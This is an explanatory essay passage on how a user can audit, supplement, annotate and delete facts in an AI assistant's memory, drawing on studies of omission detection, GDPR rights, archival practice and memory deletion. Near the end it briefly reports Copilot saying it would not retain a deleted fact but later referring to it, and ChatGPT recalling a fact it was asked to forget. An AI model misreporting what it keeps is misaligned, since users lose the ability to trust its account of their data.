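A short computer program could get every one of these right. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into the poems instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5. The researchers suspect the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line leaves it nothing to attend to. In support of this, marking each gap with "<missing line>" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning from 66.9 to 83.3. An auditor can't mark the gaps this way without already knowing where they are.

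The last row of the table comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), in which Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues reran the test while developing a standard format for describing experiments. They split the work into batches and repeated those that failed, which accounts for part of the improvement. On the code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed about 13 lines per case, although fewer than four were missing. The model dates from May 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may well have mastered this version of the task.

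Marta's version is harder because the entries in her memory are in a different order and different words from her conversations. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, point out that finding what is missing takes one comparison per passage when two texts are in the same order. If they are shuffled, each passage in one may need checking against every passage in the other, so 100 passages could take as many as 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks. On the ten that need this many comparisons, including this one, its average score fell from 0.85 to 0.51 as the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the others it fell only from 0.91 to 0.79. Marta should therefore give a model one conversation at a time instead of her whole export.

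The change of wording also causes trouble. In the clinical-notes study, eight versions of a model judge scored notes that were either complete or contained one error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges ranked the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Listing the transcript's facts first and checking them one at a time helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Human review isn't much of a safeguard. In an experiment the study cites, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and they caught other errors no more often.

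*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at deciding whether one item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. When models reviewed such lists, they noticed planted wrong items six or seven times as often as planted omissions. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost closed the gap between judging and listing, but only where a simple rule defined the set. Marta should therefore ask questions that are close to a simple rule, such as "Which of these messages mentions a relative?", and judge for herself which facts will matter to her later, since no simple rule defines those.

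In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to find omissions without asking the model. They changed one fact in the source, such as a date, and measured how much this lowered the probability a model assigned to the existing summary. The probability should drop only if the summary includes that fact, but harmless rewording also shifts it. After allowing for that, the method distinguished covered facts from omitted ones only a little better than chance, scoring 0.59 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

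For now, the best use of a model is as a second reader. Suppose Marta finds 40 facts worth keeping in 20 exported conversations, a model finds 45 in the same ones, and 36 are on both lists. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 50, so only one fact would be missing from both lists. The true number missing is probably higher, because both readers will tend to miss what she only implied. Even so, the model's list includes nine facts she overlooked, and she can check each against the memory page in a few minutes.

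| Method | Cost | Access needed | Kind of gap it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | A few minutes a day for several weeks | The assistant and its memory page | Ways of stating a fact that the assistant tends to miss, and how often |
| Two separate lists | An evening each for two people | A relative or friend who shared the events | The number of events on neither list, but not which ones |
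| Calendar, photographs and messages | An afternoon | The user's own accounts and devices | Empty weeks and missing people |
| Random prompts | Two weeks of interruptions | A phone | Ordinary activities that take up a lot of time |
| Asking the assistant about its own store | A minute | The assistant | None reliably; it can suggest subjects to think about |
| Having a model compare conversations with the memory | An hour or two, mostly spent checking its answers | Exported conversations and a copy of the memory | Facts the user stated that the memory lacks |

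## Filling gaps, marking them or leaving them

Once Marta knows that Claude's memory lacks a fact, she can supply it, note that it is missing, or leave the gap alone. She can also keep her old conversations so she or an assistant can look up facts she never thought to add.

| What is missing | A sensible choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | Add it | It affects every meal and trip |
| Co-author's absence in December | Add it with an end date | It is useless in January |
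| The auditors' reason for the grant extension | Keep the original conversation | She will rarely need it, but the wording may matter |
| Her brother's side of the argument over fees | Ask him, then add it | Claude has only her version |
| Quarrel with a colleague | Leave it out | She used an incognito chat on purpose |

### Adding the fact

Marta turns on the setting for sensitive topics and tells Claude about her illness again. She should write the entry for a reader who knows nothing else about her. "Coeliac disease, permanent: no wheat, barley, rye or ordinary soy sauce" will help with more requests than "avoids gluten". For her co-author, "Away 1–31 December 2026" is better than "away for now", because note-taking models often drop words like "for now".

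She should then ask for a week's dinner plan without mentioning the illness, since a fact on the memory page may still not reach the model. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent system whose memory held the right rule for each recurring puzzle. But the system showed the agent only six entries per task, and the rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

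### The legal right to complete a record

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them and fill in incomplete data, including by adding a statement of their own. The company normally has a month to respond.

The right probably covers notes written by a model. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that even the examiner's comments on his exam script were personal data about him. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's note that Marta "prefers trains" is personal data about her, even if she never said she prefers them.

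The Nowak judgment also limits the right. The court held that accuracy and completeness depend on the purpose of the data, so an exam candidate can't correct his wrong answers afterward, because they accurately record what he knew that day. Similarly, if Marta once typed the wrong deadline, the conversation log accurately records what she typed, and only the memory entry needs correcting.

It is harder to say when a memory is incomplete. Marta could argue that notes meant to personalize her recipes are incomplete if they don't mention her illness. Anthropic could reply that it designed the memory to be selective and leaves out health information to protect her. Her argument would be stronger if the omission made an existing entry misleading, as when Tomas's notes record his love of Thai food but not his peanut allergy. Even if she won, Article 16 doesn't clearly require an assistant to use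 her statement in its answers.

Telling the assistant is usually much quicker than making a legal request. The right matters more for data that Marta can't edit, such as a background profile that the product doesn't fully display. Companies should also find it easier to correct a memory entry, which is ordinary text, than something a model learned in training. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct a public figure's date of birth in ChatGPT's answers.

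### When other people add their side

A supplementary statement would help Marta's brother more than it would help her. If Claude has saved "Brother is avoiding paying for father's care", her brother may not be able to prove the entry false, because it records an opinion. But he could ask to add that he is between jobs and will pay from January.

Community archives give people a similar chance to describe themselves. The South Asian American archive that Mallick and Caswell founded scans families' photographs and papers and lets them keep the originals. It also invites immigrants to record their first day in the United States, which creates records that didn't exist before.

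Other projects add to records that already exist. Australian government files describe many Aboriginal people who had no say in what officials wrote, including children the state had taken from their families. Researchers at Monash University worked with Koorie people in Victoria on ways to let them attach their own accounts to such files. The official version stays as evidence of what the government did, and later readers also see the accounts of the people it describes.

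In the same way, Marta could change the entry about her brother to "Marta thinks her brother is avoiding the fees; he says he will pay from January", but she should ask him first.

Marta can write a page about her life and give it to any assistant she uses. She could keep the page if she switched products, and no model would rewrite it unless she asked. It would still have gaps, as community archives do. The work also falls on the people the original record served badly, so Marta has to write about her health while Jonas doesn't have to.

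### Keeping the original words

Marta can't add a fact she has forgotten, but she can keep the conversation where she mentioned it. Kfir and Kfir estimate 49 megabytes of text a year, so 20 years of conversations would fit in less than a gigabyte.

The researchers also propose storing the model's intermediate results, which take up far more room than the text. Each token needs about 4.5 bytes as text, but between 31,000 and 328,000 bytes as saved results in the main designs they examined. From this they estimate 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes a year, roughly 7,000 to 73,000 times the size of the text. The saved results also work only with the model that produced them, so after an upgrade the assistant would have to read the text again. The researchers haven't tested whether the scheme improves answers, so only the text is worth keeping for now.

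Fairly good evidence suggests that access to the original conversations helps. In a LongMemEval comparison that Kfir and Kfir cite, GPT-4o answered 91.8% of 97 questions correctly when it read the whole history, compared with 57.7% for ChatGPT, which ran on the same model but relied on its own memory. But reading everything isn't always best. Zep's developers report that their search system beat a model that read full histories averaging about 115,000 tokens.

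An assistant can also keep everything and search it. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that agents that ran database queries on their own logs matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, adding notes written in the background did not improve results further. Kumar was promoting his company's design, but An's experiment also favoured original text over extracted notes.

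Programming may be an exception. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found no benefit from letting coding agents search old transcripts when they had other sources of context. This result is more believable because theahura's company had built a product on the opposite assumption. Finished code preserves much of what a programmer and an agent worked out together, but what Marta typed may be the only record of her illness.

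Original text also helps correct notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments with "dreaming", in which Claude reviews its notes between sessions. In one experiment, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had noted the wrong location for a building near a cave. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), Claude kept going back over ground it had already covered because of the mistake. During a review, Claude compared the note with the session log and corrected it. Claude later got through the cave, while the version that kept the wrong note never did.

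Lorica describes a similar repair after an outright loss. Several agents were updating one table of contract terms at the same time, and it ended up with only 41 of the 57 required facts. A rebuilt version, with one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, contained all 57. The quoting may not explain all of the improvement, since the layout changed too, but nobody could have rebuilt the table without the contracts.

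One drawback of a full archive is that it includes everything Marta regrets typing. Deleting chats from a product may not remove them at once. For several months in 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted. Marta could keep her exports on an encrypted drive and delete the sensitive chats from her account. Claude would then be unable to search those chats, but she could still find them in her exports.

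### Whether more notes help

In Anthropic's Pokémon experiments, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 memory files and won one badge after about 10,000 steps. At the same point, Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. (*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) gives nine files.) Sonnet had noted nearly everything it came across, in about 978,000 characters. Fable's notes ran to 43,400 characters and were mostly strategies, goals and earlier conclusions.

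Fable 5 is more than a year newer than Sonnet and would probably have played better with either set of notes, so we can't conclude that the 413 files held Sonnet back. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have to give the same model both sets.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박, 2026) reports that, in the same research, memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 on a series of database questions, each in a new session. But 杨 reports that the benefit shrank when researchers told a model to record only its failures, a rule that would have made the notes shorter. Lorica adds that more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. The choice of notes evidently matters a great deal, and having fewer of them isn't an improvement in itself.

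Lorica advises storing what is hard to rediscover, which is close to Schellenberg's test of uniqueness. A model playing a game doesn't need to write down every character it meets because it can look at the screen again, but Claude can't look up Marta's illness if she doesn't mention it. She can also safely add the facts she needs, because going from 24 entries to 40 is far less than writing 413 files.

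She should still keep them short. Some systems load part of the memory into every new conversation, and 杨 notes that loading too much makes a model follow its instructions less well. Notes about one part of her life can also leak into answers about another. If she adds the names of all her second-year students, some may turn up when she asks for birthday present ideas for her nephew.

### Writing a gap note

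Archivists often record what they have removed. When staff at the US National Archives take a restricted document out of a file, they leave a notice in its place with details such as its type, date and the reason for the restriction. A researcher can then see that the file is incomplete and ask for a review.

Marta could put a similar notice in Claude's memory or in her standing instructions:

> This memory is incomplete. It covers my work since August 2026 and some of my preferences, but contains little about my health, family or money. If a good answer depends on one of these, ask me. A missing fact does not mean "no". This memory was last checked on 5 December 2026.

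The experiments by Min and colleagues and by Litvak and Liu give some reason to expect this to help, but neither team tested a permanent note in a consumer product. Marta should therefore try the same few requests with and without the note. If Claude asks about her health before every email, she should narrow the note to "Ask about dietary needs before suggesting food".

A more precise note would be more useful to an auditor but could reveal more.

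| Why the fact is missing | Possible note | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The product declined to save it | "One health fact not saved, 18 November, chat about recipes" | That Marta probably has an allergy or a digestive illness |
| She deleted it | "Entry about a colleague removed, 3 December" | That something happened with a colleague |
| The memory never covered it | "Nothing from meetings or from before August 2026" | Very little |

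Even a note without details can reveal private information. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have told their assistants about an illness. The assistants add "one health fact not saved" to the memories of 90 of them and, by mistake, to those of 18 of the other 900. If a manager sees the note on an employee's screen, the chance that the employee has mentioned an illness is 83% (90 out of 108), compared with 10% for a random employee.

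The safest solution is to give everyone the same note. If every memory began with "Health facts may be missing", the manager would learn nothing about any one person. The CIA faced this problem in 1975, when the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of its efforts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency refused to confirm or deny having any such records. Such a refusal protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide. Likewise, a gap note should list the subjects that a memory tends to cover poorly, whether or not the user has anything private in them.

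Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, describes a store that automatically saves a permanent version of a memory each time it changes. An auditor could use this history to find out when an entry disappeared and recover it. But the history would also keep text the user wanted deleted, so for a sensitive entry it would be better to erase the text and keep only the date of the change.

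### The case for forgetting

In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that forgetting was the norm for most of history because remembering took effort. Cheap storage and easy search reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom US border officials turned away in 2006 after they searched the internet and found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s.

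Mayer-Schönberger worried that complete records give power to whoever holds them, and that they tie people to what they once did or believed. His main remedy was an expiry date, which people would choose when they saved information. He hoped that choosing a date would make people think about how long they needed the information, though he didn't expect it to stop anyone determined to keep a copy.

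*Total Recall*, by Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell, made the opposite case the same year. It proposed that people record nearly everything and keep the archive under their own control. Mayer-Schönberger doubted that even a complete archive could restore the context of an old event. Meg Leta Ambrose, a legal scholar, questioned his starting point in a 2013 article, *It's About Time*. She pointed out that the internet doesn't keep everything, because much online content disappears fairly quickly on its own.

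Assistants' memories partly support both sides. Assistants forget many facts on their own, as Ambrose would expect, but not necessarily the ones people want forgotten. For example, an assistant could still remember Marta's irritation with a reviewer after forgetting her co-author's travel dates.

Expiry dates suit this kind of record rather well, because Marta often knows how long a fact will matter. The entry about her co-author's absence can expire on 1 January, while the one about her illness can stay indefinitely. Some organizations set retention limits, which are much cruder because they depend only on when an entry last changed.

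Removing outdated facts can also improve the answers. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts had reversed since the agent first recorded them. The agent scored 0.31 with no memory, 0.21 with a memory it only added to, and 0.95 when the system retired outdated memories. This is an extreme case, since most of what Claude knows about Marta will still be true next month.

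Marta's quarrel with her colleague is a good example of a gap to leave. An entry about it might help Claude draft a careful email to the colleague, but it could also make every later email colder than she intended. If they make up, she would have to remember to update the entry.

### Asking without being remembered

A user can also get help with a subject without telling the assistant that it concerns her. Zannettou and colleagues built a tool for this called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a more general wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

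The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the reworded messages revealed less about the user than the originals, and two of the researchers, checking by hand, judged that at least 96% did. The researchers also judged that 87% to 91% of the reworded messages still got a useful answer, depending on how they had set up the model.

This test was small, and it measured how personal the wording sounded, not whether ChatGPT saved less. The researchers also chose messages that had led to a memory on first mention, so they didn't need to replay the rest of the conversation. Messages that rely on earlier context could be harder to reword. The question also stays in the chat history, so someone who asks about quitting cannabis every night for a month still reveals a lot.

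The method works best for one-off questions. Marta could ask for "gluten-free dinners" and get a good list without mentioning coeliac disease, but she would have to say "gluten-free" every time. A general question also leaves out details that might make the advice safer. For example, the best way to quit a drug may depend on what else the person takes.

### Deleting a fact and its traces

Deleting an entry doesn't always leave the gap the user wanted. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows this with three products. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it came up again in the next exchange. In Copilot, she removed a fact from the saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain it but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat. In Gemini, she deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed where the user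 lived.

The third case is the hardest to fix, because the remaining messages may not contain the deleted words. If Marta tells an assistant that she lives in Paris and then asks where to walk this weekend, the reply might suggest the banks of the Seine. A search for "Paris" won't find that reply, but any model that reads it can guess the city.

Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by how information travels. The model receives certain earlier messages, its context, whenever it writes a reply. If message *m* was in the context of a reply, the reply may contain something from *m*, and so may any later reply that had the first one in its context. The set to delete is:

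Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

The definition is strict because it includes every reply generated with the message in context, even if the model made no use of it. If Marta sends 20 messages and gets 20 replies, and the model rereads the whole conversation each time, deleting her first message would mean deleting all 20 replies too.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the number of messages that must be deleted by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it used. If the model had needed Marta's location for just three replies, and no later reply drew on those, the system would delete four messages instead of 21. Ohrimenko reports a high rate of successful deletion with little loss of usefulness. However, the formula covers only the model's replies. If Marta later typed "It's raining on the Left Bank again", the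 system would have to recognize that the message matched her request.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini don't offer this kind of deletion, so Marta has to approximate it. She should delete the memory entry, the chat in which she mentioned the fact and any later chat that relied on it. To find those chats, she should search for the fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. For what she said about her brother's money, she would search for "care home", "fees" and "instalments". Then she can open a new chat and ask for a friendly email to her brother about their father. If the draft offers him more time to pay, some trace of the fact remains.
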